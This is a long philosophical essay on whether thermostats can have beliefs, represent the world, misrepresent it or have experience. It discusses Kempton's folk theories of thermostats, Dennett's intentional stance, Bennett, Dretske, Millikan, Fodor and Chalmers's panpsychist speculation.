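Dennett thought that treating a thermostat as having beliefs is a handy and mostly harmless crutch for people with little mechanical aptitude. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), by the anthropologist Willett Kempton, provides some evidence on how handy it is. Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and found that they had two different theories of what a thermostat does.

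According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and turns the furnace on and off to keep it steady. People who held this theory described the thermostat as "feeling it is too cold", and Kempton summed up their picture of it as a little person with a switch. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace produces, as a gas pedal controls an engine. A well-educated man Kempton calls Bill explained the valve theory in detail while insisting he was ignorant about thermostats.

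Someone who comes home to a cold house would set the thermostat differently under each theory. Bill might turn the dial up high to get a lot of hot air quickly. On the feedback theory this is pointless, because the furnace has only one speed and a higher setting just makes it run for longer. The feedback theory is right about the furnace, but Kempton cites a study of 38 new houses in Wales in which 62 per cent of the residents questioned said that turning the thermostat up full would heat a cold house faster. He estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

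People take the intentional stance towards one another without effort, but many don't take it towards thermostats. During his interview, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off at night. Seven months later, he said he had soon forgotten it and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before.

This hurt Bill less than one might expect, because the valve theory, according to Kempton, gives about as many useful predictions as the feedback theory. It correctly implies that a higher setting uses more fuel, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. One woman's husband, who held the feedback theory, wrongly argued that turning the thermostat down at night saved nothing because the furnace would have to reheat the house in the morning. Kempton also argued that people who come in from the cold will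 feel warm sooner if they turn the dial past its normal setting for a while, because warmer air heats their clothes and skin faster and makes up for walls that are still cold. Knowing what the thermostat "wants" does not help predict these effects, because they depend on the house and the people in it.

Kempton's study shows that the feedback theory predicts the furnace's behavior better than the valve theory does. But someone who thinks of the thermostat as an automatic switch will make the same predictions as someone who imagines it as a little person, so the study doesn't show that attributing beliefs to the thermostat improves the predictions. The switch may even be the better picture, since a person told to make the house very hot might try to heat it faster. To know that the thermostat can't do this, a householder has to know that the furnace has one speed, which is a fact about its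 design.

### Engineers and Martians

Dennett admitted that a heating engineer can understand a thermostat completely without mentioning beliefs. This suggests the objection that if a thing is a believer because the intentional stance helps us predict it, it might be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs invite this objection, since he wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that these reasons all come from limits on what we can find out and work out. Dennett agreed that it would be intolerable for belief to depend on the observer in this way.

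The philosopher Robert Nozick strengthened the objection by imagining Martians who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. They can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street, including those in the ink marks that will record the day's closing prices, without treating anyone as having beliefs. It seems to follow that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

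Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have placed the order with quite different movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Each of these would be an order for 500 shares. Martians who saw only the movements would miss this pattern, although it exists whether or not anyone notices it.

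Dennett also imagined a human and a Martian competing to make predictions. A woman answers the telephone and learns that someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up a bottle of wine on the way. The human listener predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating the car's path through every junction, so the human's success looks like magic to him. Dennett noticed that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes with someone must already think of his rival as having beliefs. He concluded that the Martians must have the concept of belief, even if they might not apply it to us.

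A particle-by-particle account of thermostats would also miss a pattern, since a metal strip and a chip can keep a room at the same temperature. However, the switching rule, which belongs to the design stance, describes this pattern completely. Dennett claimed that the patterns in human behaviour can be described only from the intentional stance. His answer to the Martians therefore supports attributing beliefs to the stockbroker but not to the thermostat. The AI researcher Laurent Orseau and colleagues later found a mathematical way to compare descriptions from the design and intentional stances.

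*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay about agency written with AI safety in mind, takes Dennett's Martian story to show that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on the observer's ability to model it. Dennett admitted that he had sometimes invited this reading, but he wanted to discourage it. In his view, people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

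Stich objected that a test based on predictive success ignores what is going on inside the system. Dennett had granted elsewhere that discovering that some people were organic puppets under remote control from Mars would upset our view of them as believers. Stich pointed out that the puppets would be just as predictable after the discovery as before, so by Dennett's test they should still count as believers. A thermostat would be even easier to fake. Someone hidden behind the wall could read a thermometer and work the switch by hand, and her beliefs would then explain the switching.

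### Half a dozen beliefs or three

Dennett thought his test severely constrains what is inside a believer, and he used the thermostat to explain why. He began by granting the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs: that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is or isn't running, and that it should turn on the boiler when it wants more warmth. McCarthy had allowed it only three beliefs and had denied that it has any opinion about whether the heat is on.

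Dennett and McCarthy did not disagree about how thermostats work. If one list of beliefs is better by Dennett's test, it should predict something the other does not, but it is hard to think of an example. Suppose the boiler runs out of fuel at 06:10. The thermostat's contact stays closed, so on Dennett's list the thermostat may now falsely believe that the boiler is on, while on McCarthy's it has no belief about the boiler. Both lists predict that the contact will stay closed while the room is cold, and nothing the thermostat does later will favour either one. Dennett's list makes the thermostat look more rational, because it gives the thermostat a reason to turn on the boiler, while McCarthy's is simpler.

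Dennett accepted that two interpretations might be about equally good and better than any others. He held that there would then be no fact about which was right, although it would be a fact that they were tied. He thought such ties were negligible in practice for people, and cited McCarthy's comparison with codebreaking. Ties are to be expected for a thermostat because it does so little. If the two lists are tied, the thermostat definitely believes only what both include. It can believe that the room is too cold, but there is no fact about whether it has a belief about the boiler.

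Dennett's rule of ascribing the beliefs a system ought to have doesn't decide between the competing ascriptions. Stich doubted that the rule could settle such questions even for a frog. He asked whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying off to the right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth.

### The enriched thermostat

Dennett then withdrew the beliefs he had granted the thermostat, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and replaced their terms with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants the A to be more F. The letters don't specify what the device controls, and neither does its mechanism, which could regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had different attachments.

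| Use | A | F | G | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | the room | hot | cold | turn on the boiler |
| Water supply | the tank | full | empty | open the inlet |
| Railway | the train | fast | slow | open the throttle |

The switching rule is the same in each case, and only what the device is attached to determines whether the 19 stands for degrees, litres or miles an hour. Dennett said that the thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler simply because someone has attached the thermostat to that boiler.

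Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat more ways to learn about the temperature. It gets an eye to recognise huddled, shivering people and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It also gets some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can work out that it is probably somewhere cold. It can also choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each of its beliefs now has more possible sources and effects.

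Each sense or ability added to the thermostat makes it harder to use for anything else. The ability to see shivering people, for example, is useless in a device that controls a water tank. Dennett described this in terms borrowed from logic, where a model matches symbols to things in the world in a way that makes sense of everything the device does. The plain thermostat has many models, and the enriched one has fewer. If we keep adding senses and abilities, we eventually reach a device with only one model in practice, though others remain possible in principle. We then say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, partly because we can't imagine anywhere else it would work.

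The enriched device is also sensitive to changes in its surroundings. If someone moved it to another house at the same temperature, it would detect different rooms and people and change its state to suit them, while a plain thermostat's state would stay the same. Only a complicated mechanism could respond to so much, so this sensitivity provides the constraint on a believer's internal workings that Dennett had promised. It partly answers Stich by making those workings matter to some extent, but a puppet under skilled enough control could respond just as well.

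Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. He held that thermostats, household robots and people differ only in degree, though so greatly that understanding a thermostat helps very little in understanding a person. But even if no single addition creates belief, the plain thermostat may have none. Similarly, a bare chin has no beard, even though no single added hair would turn it into a bearded one.

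### Bennett's unity condition

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposed a way to exclude thermostats while keeping most of Dennett's theory. He first asked why anyone should explain an animal's movements by its beliefs when chemistry offers explanations that are broader, deeper and potentially more precise. We often don't know the chemistry, but that only justifies talking about beliefs until we do. Bennett's better reason is that beliefs and desires can show what otherwise unlike episodes have in common. His "unity condition" allows us to ascribe beliefs and desires to something only when they unify episodes in this way.

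He imagined an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers all of this behaviour, so attributing beliefs to the animal would add nothing. Another animal finds its food by various smells and sounds, and gets it by running, swimming, climbing or killing. No single stimulus or movement occurs every time. On each occasion, the animal either could do something to get food or was in a situation similar enough to mislead it. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food-getting, so we may say that the animal wants food and thinks its actions will get it some.

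The thermostat resembles the animal with tentacles. It responds only to the temperature of its strip, and it can only open or close a contact. The three-line switching rule covers this behaviour, including the effect of the thermostat's one bit of memory. Saying that the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C does not connect any behaviours that the rule leaves separate.

Bennett conceded that the thermostat has the "bare skeleton" of belief and desire, because it does what will bring about a certain result. An ordinary vending machine lacks even this, because nothing it does gets coins into it. He agreed with Dennett that justification for ascribing beliefs comes in degrees, but thought that for some things there is no justification at all. He judged the thermostat by how complex its behaviour is, and in what way, not by whether people had built it.

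The enriched thermostat does much better on Dennett's test. It can learn that the house is cold from its strip, from shivering people or from what someone tells it, and it can respond by running the boiler, buying fuel or checking for draughts. The best description of what these episodes share is that the thermostat could do something to keep people warm.

An engineer might open up the system and find only separate rules, one linking shivering people to the boiler and another linking an empty fuel tank to the dealer. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, relied on this possibility in his reply to Bennett. He wrote that one theorist's unifying concept is another's "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms", a tropism being an automatic response to a stimulus. He held that all systems, including humans, only approximate a perfect response to what is appropriate,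 some better than others.

Bennett had already suggested testing whether a unifying concept is more than shorthand by asking whether it predicts anything new. Suppose the food-seeking animal has never been seen to dig, and now has to dig to reach its food. Its past successes give us reason to expect it to dig if its ancestors evolved its rules of behavior because they led to food, or if the animal can learn which movements work, but not if it succeeded through a chance collection of rules. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a similar problem for AI systems. Even if a system has seemed to pursue a goal in every situation so far, we need a further reason, such as evidence about its mechanism, to expect it to do so in very different situations.

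We can apply this test to the enriched thermostat by propping open the front door on a cold morning, a situation its designers never considered. A device with only a fixed list of rules will keep burning fuel. A device that has learned what makes houses cold might ask someone to shut the door, and an observer who thought it wanted to keep people warm would have some reason to expect this. The plain thermostat can't surprise anyone in this way, because an open door affects it only by cooling the strip.

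Dennett agreed that evolution or learning could justify such predictions, and said he did not see how this differed from his own view. He and Bennett still disagreed about the simplest cases. Dennett had written that nothing without a great deal of complexity could be an intentional system "of any interest", and Bennett wanted him to say that nothing simpler is genuinely intentional.

Dennett's treatment of the lectern supports Bennett. He excluded the lectern because ascribing beliefs to it gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. The same is true of a thermostat for anyone who knows its switching rule. Dennett could reply that ascribing beliefs to it is useful for the many people who don't know the rule. But then the thermostat would be a believer for some observers and not for others, a conclusion he had called intolerable.

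## What a thermostat's state is about and whether it can be wrong

Dennett and Bennett asked when it is worth treating something as a believer. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Jerry Fodor began instead with the fact that every belief is about something and can be false. Each tried to explain how a physical state could have these two features without anyone interpreting it.

### A candle under the sensor

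In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy imagined telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". Suppose the room is at 17 °C with the heater on, and the flame warms the bimetallic strip to 25 °C. The strip bends, the contact opens and the heater goes off, so the room gets colder. On McCarthy's description, the thermostat now falsely believes that the room is too hot.

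Someone else could describe the same event without mentioning a mistake. The strip is at 25 °C and has bent as far as a strip at 25 °C should. If the open contact means only that the strip is hot, the thermostat's state is correct. No part has failed, unlike in McCarthy's house, where a valve stuck. Whether there is an error therefore depends entirely on whether the thermostat's state is about the room or the strip.

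Causal theories of content try to explain how thoughts can be about things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. Whether a thermostat's state can be wrong depends on what that state is about. If it is about the room, it can be wrong whenever the strip and the room differ in temperature. If it is about the strip, it can hardly ever be wrong, which makes it a poor candidate for a belief, because a match that is almost guaranteed doesn't count as being right.

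### Indication and function

Dretske developed his account in "Misrepresentation" (1986) and *Explaining Behavior* (1988). It starts from indication. As Stich explains in *Building Belief* (1990), one state indicates another if the first would not have occurred unless the second had. Smoke, for example, indicates fire. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year and, if the tree stood in a dry place, that the year was wet. The ring indicates these things whether or not anyone looks at it.

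A state cannot indicate something that isn't so. If a tree can grow a wide ring in a bad year, its wide rings don't indicate good years. Dretske therefore added the idea of function. Feser (2010), summarising the 1986 paper, gives the example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. We still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. For Dretske, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

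Dretske points out in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It* that the alcohol in a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature only because we use it to tell us the temperature. The same alcohol bottled as medicine would still expand in the warmth, but without that function it could not be wrong about anything.

By this definition the thermostat represents temperature. An engineer built the strip into the switch because its bend indicates temperature, so indicating temperature is the strip's function. But the bend indicates the temperature of the strip itself, of the air touching it and, in normal conditions, of the room. Dretske held that a thermometer does not represent which thing has the temperature it shows, and that to learn this, one has to find out where the thermometer is. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) quotes this passage and objects that a Nest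 thermostat displays the temperature "downstairs". A plain thermostat has no such label. Its open contact may mean only "too hot here", in which case the candle makes it wrong if "here" means the room, but not if "here" means the inch of air around the strip.

Stich doubts that function can settle what a state is about. He describes a rat in a box where one switch turns on a light and also connects a bar to a food dispenser. After training, the rat presses the bar when the light comes on. The brain state that causes the pressing indicates that the light is on, that the switch is closed and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich found nothing in the idea of function that shows which of these the state is supposed to indicate. With a thermostat, we can ask the engineer, who will say that it is supposed to track the room's temperature. But then the state's content comes from the engineer's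 intentions, as Searle thought.

Stich also argues that it can be unclear what a state indicates. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and they are fooled by viceroys, which look like monarchs but lack the poison. The bird's inner state indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but where viceroys are common it indicates only that the butterfly is one or the other. Viceroys thin out gradually between the two regions, and there is no point at which what the state indicates changes. The same is true of thermostats and flames. The open contact indicates a warm room in a hall without a fireplace, but above a busy hearth it indicates only that the room is warm or the fire is lit. If a child holds up a candle to the thermostat once a winter, there may be no fact about which of the two it indicates, and so no fact about whether the candle has made it wrong.

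Dretske described a similar problem in 1986 involving certain marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field, which they follow down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. A bar magnet can lead them the wrong way. We could say that they then misrepresent where the safe water is, or that they correctly register the magnetic field around them, and Dretske saw no good reason to insist on the first description.

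His remedy was to require more than one route to the same state and the ability to learn new ones. Dennett's enriched thermostat, which has several ways of detecting the cold, would qualify if it kept learning more. Its state couldn't simply mean that a sign on some fixed list was present, because the list would keep changing while the state's connection with cold rooms stayed the same. A plain thermostat has one route and can't learn another, so by this standard the candle does not give it a definite false belief. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that adding learning still doesn't make misrepresentation possible. At any given moment the enriched device has some list of signs, and its state can be read as meaning, correctly, that one of them is present.

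### Who did the wiring

In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske also wanted to show how the meaning of an internal state could affect what a system does. A thermostat's metal strip closes a circuit because of its shape, and a nerve cell fires because of its chemistry, so it isn't obvious that meaning adds anything to the explanation.

Dretske's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate it with a thermostat that someone has wired to a garage door. When the day gets warmer, the thermostat's strip bends and closes the circuit, which starts the motor and opens the door. The rising temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever led to the wiring, and it explains why the thermostat controls a garage door at all. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the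 house, wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

Meaning can be part of a structuring cause. An engineer connected the strip to the furnace because the strip indicates temperature. In the rat, training rather than an engineer makes a similar connection. Before training, the brain state that indicates the light has no effect on the rat's paw. Pressing the bar brings food only when the light is on, so rewarded presses gradually connect that state to the paw movement that presses the bar. If the state had not indicated the light, training would not have made the connection.

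Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for some output of a system, of type $B$, to be an action governed by thought:

1. The system has internal states of type $R$ that correlate with a feature $E$ of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce $B$ when it is in an $R$-state.
3. It learns this partly because $R$-states correlate with $E$.

When a system meets all the conditions, Dretske counts the $R$-state as a belief, or at least a primitive one. The thermostat meets the first condition but fails the second because it came from the factory with the strip already connected to the switch.

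Dretske considered this a difference in kind. The strip's connection with temperature influenced the wiring only because an engineer knew about it, so the engineer's beliefs are part of the explanation and need explaining too. In the rat, the connection between brain state and light affected the wiring through the rewards, and the rat's brain would have changed in the same way if nobody had known what the state indicated. Dretske wanted an account of thought that did not use thought as an ingredient, following the maxim he used as an essay title, *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*. Butlin notes that in 1993 he declared genuine artificial intelligence impossible because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. This is odd, because he had discussed artificial networks that learn in his book.

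The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Dretske drew. Beliefs can't all come from the beliefs of designers, because then there would be no first belief, but this doesn't rule out beliefs that do come from a designer.

Dennett objected in 1991 that Dretske had not explained why the connection must come from learning instead of evolution or design. Butlin considers the easy reply, that thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents, and finds it unsatisfying. The plant is the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, presumably because some internal state tracks the season. This reply can't help someone who wants to know whether thermostats have beliefs, because it assumes the answer. Dretske's better reply was that natural selection explains why there are many plants of this type, but not why the internal state of one particular plant changes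 the colour of its flowers. That is due to the genes the plant happened to inherit. Learning, by contrast, changes the connections inside a single animal.

Butlin objects that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label photographs because its training strengthened links such as the one between patterns of activity that went with pandas and the label "panda". It satisfies every condition, although Butlin thinks it pursues no goal and is not an agent. This counts against Dretske's theory as an account of agency more than as an account of belief. A network that labels a badger "panda" has made an error by the standard of its own training, but the same can't be said of the thermostat and the candle. Lockery and Stich find that the theory fits what neuroscientists know about conditioning and gives animal psychologists a useful notion of representation,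 but they think it is a poor model of human belief.

### Content from natural selection

For Millikan, evolution can do what Dretske reserved for learning. On her theory, a thing's function is roughly whatever its ancestors did that explains why things of that type kept being reproduced. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping kept earlier animals alive, and a malformed heart that can't pump still has that function. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan (2021) adds that even something entirely new, found in only one individual, can have a function that comes from evolutionary history. A new thought can have a function because the mechanism that produced it evolved to produce thoughts suited to the circumstances.

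Millikan determines the content of a signal by looking at how its user responds to it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call means that there is a leopard because climbing a tree is the right response to one. Similarly, according to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the magnets in marine bacteria represent the direction away from oxygen, not north, because only the absence of oxygen makes it useful to swim that way.

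This method implies that the thermostat's signal is about the room, because the furnace uses the signal, and burning fuel is the right response when the room is cold, whatever the temperature of the strip. The candle flame has therefore made the signal false.

The remaining doubt is whether an engineer can replace natural selection as the source of a thermostat's function. Millikan allows that artefacts get functions from their makers' intentions. Thermostats also have a history somewhat like that of hearts, because manufacturers kept copying the designs that held rooms at the right temperature and dropped the ones that didn't. Searle would say that the thermostat's content is then borrowed from the customers instead of the engineer, since their wishes decided which designs survived. But human purposes in a thing's history are not enough to make its content second-hand. Shepherds' wishes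 decided which sheepdogs survived, and nobody concludes that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep belongs to the shepherd.

If this is right, a thermostat's state can be about the room and can be wrong, but it may still fall short of a belief. Millikan thought that the bacteria's signals both describe the world and direct action, with no separation between the two, and the same is true of a thermostat's closed contact. She listed six ways human thought differs from such signals. For example, people can store a representation for later, draw inferences from it, and represent that something is not so. A thermostat can't store the information that the room was cold last night or infer from it that somebody left a window open.

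The usual objection to Millikan's theory is that natural selection doesn't make content precise enough. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that this problem has done much to persuade people that the whole project might fail. It arises for Stich's question about what a frog believes when it sees an insect, since the frog's evolutionary history seems to fit "black dot there" as well as "food there". Considering how the signal is used favours "food", but it causes trouble for the thermostat. Burning fuel is the right response to a cold room only because people are uncomfortable in one. The closed contact may therefore mean that somebody needs heat, which would make it false whenever the house is empty, even at 17 °C. The reasoning for taking the contact to be about the room rather than the strip gives no obvious reason to stop at the room.

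Dennett would not expect a precise answer to the question of what a thermostat's state is about. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), Millikan traces her disagreement with him to his view that the intentional stance is more basic than the design stance. If we can discover what something is for only by interpreting it as the work of a rational designer, whether an engineer or evolution, there will always be some freedom in how we interpret it.

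### Whether the past should matter

Dretske and Millikan both make content depend on history, which has a strange result. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses the standard example, a creature that forms by chance and matches a living person particle for particle. It would talk and act just as the person does, but on these theories its states are not about anything, because it has no history of learning or selection.

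Suppose a surgeon gives an untrained rat the same neural connection that another rat acquired by training, so that the two brains are alike in every respect that matters. Both rats press the bar when the light comes on, and both will behave the same way in any later test. According to Dretske, only the trained rat believes that the light is on. But we ordinarily ascribe beliefs to explain and predict what an animal will do, and the difference between the rats doesn't help us do either.

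Dretske accepts that what someone thinks depends on more than the present state of their brain. He compares thoughts to printed words, which get their meaning from their role in a system of communication and not from the shape of the ink. History certainly matters in some such cases. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, even if shops accept it. The banknote comparison helps less with belief, because a forged note and a real one differ in legal standing, while nobody has identified anything that the surgeon's rat lacks except the history itself.

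A defender of Dretske could require the ability to learn instead of a history of learning. Both rats will eventually stop pressing the bar if the food stops coming, while a thermostat wired by mistake to an air conditioner will go on cooling a cold house until someone intervenes. This requirement depends only on what each can do now, which anyone can test, and it still excludes the thermostat. But Dretske's explanation would no longer cover the surgeon's rat, which presses the bar because of what the surgeon did. The meaning of its brain state will not explain why that state is connected to pressing the bar until experience has had a chance to maintain or change the connection.

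### Fodor's criterion

Fodor looked for a test that ignored history. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), he asked why someone who ascribes mental representations to people shouldn't also ascribe them to paramecia, single-celled organisms that respond to light. His answer concerns which properties a system can respond to. Some properties, such as temperature and brightness, figure in laws of nature, and a sensor can respond to them directly. Other properties, such as being a crumpled shirt, don't figure in laws, so no sensor could respond to them directly, but people notice crumpled shirts all the time. Fodor thought that they must do it by detecting properties such as colour and shape and inferring the rest, and that this inference requires mental representations.

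The thermostat fails this test. Temperature is a standard example of a property that figures in laws, and the expansion of brass and steel explains everything the strip does. This agrees with Bennett's view, repeated in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, that a single mechanism explains all of the thermostat's apparently purposeful behaviour.

One objection to Fodor's criterion draws on his own account of how people recognise shirts. If people recognise shirts by their colour and shape, then a complete explanation could mention only colours and shapes, which do figure in laws, and leave out the shirts. Fodor therefore needs a reason for saying that people respond to the shirt itself, and that reason must not also apply to a front-door lock, which turns for the house key and not for other keys, although there are no laws about house keys. The natural reply is that the lock responds only to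 the shape of the metal and makes no inference. But then inference is what separates people from locks, and whether the property figures in laws is only a rough sign of inference.

The candle case suggests that Fodor's criterion can also mislead by excluding too much. A heating controller might have sensors in six places, compare their readings, ignore one that disagrees wildly with the rest, and work out the room's temperature from the others. A candle under one sensor would not affect it. The controller would be acting somewhat like a person who sees the flame and discounts the thermometer, and it would have a much better claim than a plain thermostat to be responding to the room rather than to a piece of metal. Fodor's criterion would still exclude it, because it works out only a temperature.

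## Chalmers on whether a thermostat has experience

A thermostat's state could represent the room, or even misrepresent it, without the thermostat experiencing anything, so the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Fodor leave open whether it has experience. Chalmers has taken this question more seriously than most philosophers. He discussed it in a commentary on Dan Lloyd's paper "What is it like to be a net?" and at greater length in chapter 8 of *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

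### From a small network to a thermostat

Dan Lloyd was looking for the simplest processing that could underlie experience, and he chose small artificial neural networks, including NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asked why the search should stop at such networks. A thermostat is much like a network with one unit, since it takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. Lloyd also wanted a model to capture distinctions that matter in our world. A thermostat does this by distinguishing hot from cold, as NETtalk does by distinguishing English sounds.

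Lloyd also emphasised that a network can hold several pieces of information in the same units at once, much as someone looking at a Tudor cottage takes in many things about it together. A thermostat can't do this, but Chalmers doubted that experience has to be so rich. In his example, a damaged creature that had lost every ability to tell things apart except feeling hot and cold would still be experiencing something.

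Chalmers then considered the abilities that people often think experience requires. The ability to report an experience isn't necessary, because dogs and cats presumably have experiences and can't report them. The ability to think about one's own experience also seems unnecessary. We seem to experience the edges of our visual field without thinking about them, and a dog might see perfectly well without thinking about its seeing. Some people say instead that experience requires complexity, but that explains nothing until they say what the complexity is for. Living things must be complex to adapt and reproduce, but nobody has identified a similar reason why experience would require complexity.

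Chalmers thought that only a modest requirement for experience could be justified. The essential features of human colour vision seem to be that the brain distinguishes colours and makes the result available throughout the system for controlling behaviour. Similarly, a thermostat distinguishes warm from cold and uses the result to control a heater.

The thermostat may not meet even this requirement. A driver who sees a red light can brake, mention it to a passenger or remember it later, whereas the bend in a thermostat's strip affects only one contact. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers linked experience to information that central systems can use to control behaviour in a widespread way, and a thermostat has no central systems. He could reply that the strip's information is available to every part of the thermostat that could use it, since the contact is the only such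 part. But then the requirement is so easy to meet that meeting it is hardly evidence of experience.

The commentary also concludes that NETtalk does not explain experience, a point that would stand even if thermostats had none. Lloyd conceded that NETtalk feels nothing and is only a model of experience. Chalmers found this harder to believe than the claim that NETtalk does feel something, because a model has to explain what it models. NETtalk might help explain how a system makes distinctions and uses them, but not why doing so should feel like anything. This gap is obvious in a thermostat because it is simple enough to understand completely, whereas in a very large network one can suppose that the explanation lies in parts nobody has understood yet. For this reason, Chalmers thought that a more complex model would not help.

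Chalmers did think that such models could explain the structure of experience. If we assume that differences between experiences match differences in processing, a model of how the brain sorts colours can show why orange looks more like red than like green. But the model can't explain why the assumption holds.

In the commentary, Chalmers rebuts some reasons for denying that a thermostat has experience, but he gives no positive reason to think it does. He then argues that nothing about the device's processing could explain why it would have experience. To go further, he needed a principle connecting processing with experience, which he proposed in his book.

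### Information with two aspects

The principle concerns information as the engineer Claude Shannon defined it, the selection of one state from a set of possible states. Information in this sense doesn't have to be about anything. Chalmers called the set of possible states, together with the differences between them, an information space. A physical object realises an information space when differences in the object affect something further along a chain of causes, as the position of a switch affects whether a lamp is lit.

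Experiences also form information spaces. Simple colour experiences vary in three ways, so each has a place in a three-dimensional space. The brain must contain a matching space, because people can compare and match colours according to where they fall in it. Chalmers suggested that this is no accident, and that a basic law of nature gives information two aspects, one physical and one experiential. His argument about the thermostat can be set out as follows:

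1. Information, or at least some of it, has an experiential aspect as well as a physical one.
2. A thermostat physically realises a small information space. It has three states, which lead to heating, to cooling and to no action.
3. There is no clear point on the way down from people to thermostats at which experience would stop.
4. It is therefore reasonable to suppose that each of the thermostat's three states comes with an experience.

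The three states match the three beliefs that McCarthy ascribed to his thermostat. By Shannon's measure, a state chosen from three equally likely ones carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits. Chalmers expected the experiences to be just as simple, with three states that differ from one another and have no other structure. He suggested thinking of a visual field that is all black, all white or all grey, but added that even this is far too rich, because a visual field has dimensions. We probably can't imagine what the thermostat's experience would be like.

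Chalmers admitted he had no conclusive argument for the first premise. His most interesting support for it comes from how people talk about their experiences. When someone sees red, the parts of her brain that produce speech have no access to the wavelength of the light or the firing of her nerve cells. They receive only a position in the colour space. If we ask her how red differs from green, she can only say that they look different. Information alone is enough to explain why she says this. Chalmers thought that whatever explains what we say about experience is a good candidate for the basis of experience.

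This reasoning does little to support the conclusion about thermostats. It links information to experience through a system that makes judgements about its own states, which a thermostat does not do. Someone could accept everything Chalmers wrote about colour and still conclude that information has an experiential aspect only in systems that can notice which state they are in. Chalmers would object that a mouse probably can't do this either, and that mice surely have experiences.

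### Where experience would stop

Chalmers argued for the third premise by starting with people and moving down through dogs, mice, lizards, fish and slugs to simple neural networks and finally thermostats. Few people doubt that dogs have experiences. A mouse perceives its surroundings much as we do, but in less detail, so it is natural to suppose that its experiences are simpler too. The same reasoning applies to a fish and then to a slug.

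Chalmers found it more natural to think that experience gets simpler in step with perception than that it stops somewhere on this scale. If it stopped suddenly, an animal with fairly rich experiences would have a slightly simpler neighbour on the scale with none. If it faded faster than perception, some animals would make many distinctions but experience only a few of them. On his view, the simplest experience would belong to the simplest perceiver, and a thermostat is about as simple as a perceiver can be.

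Chalmers rejected the reply, suggested by the earlier comparison with a beard, that experience could begin without beginning at any exact step. Whether a man with a few hundred hairs is bald may have no definite answer, because it depends on how we use the word, but it is much harder to believe the same about whether a slug feels anything. If there is always an answer, experience must begin at some exact point, and any point we choose looks arbitrary.

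A few pages later, however, Chalmers described a way for experience to begin gradually. Simple systems might have what he called protophenomenal properties, which are not experiences but could make up experiences when combined in the right way. In that case, a thermostat would have these properties but no experience, and experience would not appear suddenly at any point on the scale from thermostat to mouse. He admitted that nobody understands what these properties would be. But if they are possible, the third premise doesn't require thermostats to feel anything.

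There is also no reason for the scale to end at thermostats. A light switch has two states, and a rock has many as it expands and contracts. Chalmers accepted that if experience accompanies the information in a thermostat, it is probably found wherever one thing causes another, a view close to panpsychism. He thought this would make experience more like other fundamental properties, such as mass, which occur throughout the universe.

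### How confident Chalmers was

Chalmers subtitled chapter 8 "Some Speculation" and warned that its ideas were the most likely in the book to be entirely wrong. He thought that the basic theory of consciousness would more likely than not turn out to be something other than what he proposed there. He considered it very much an open question whether experience is everywhere, and was much more confident that experience is something over and above the physical facts. He guessed that only some kinds of information have an experiential aspect, but that the information in a thermostat might be among them.

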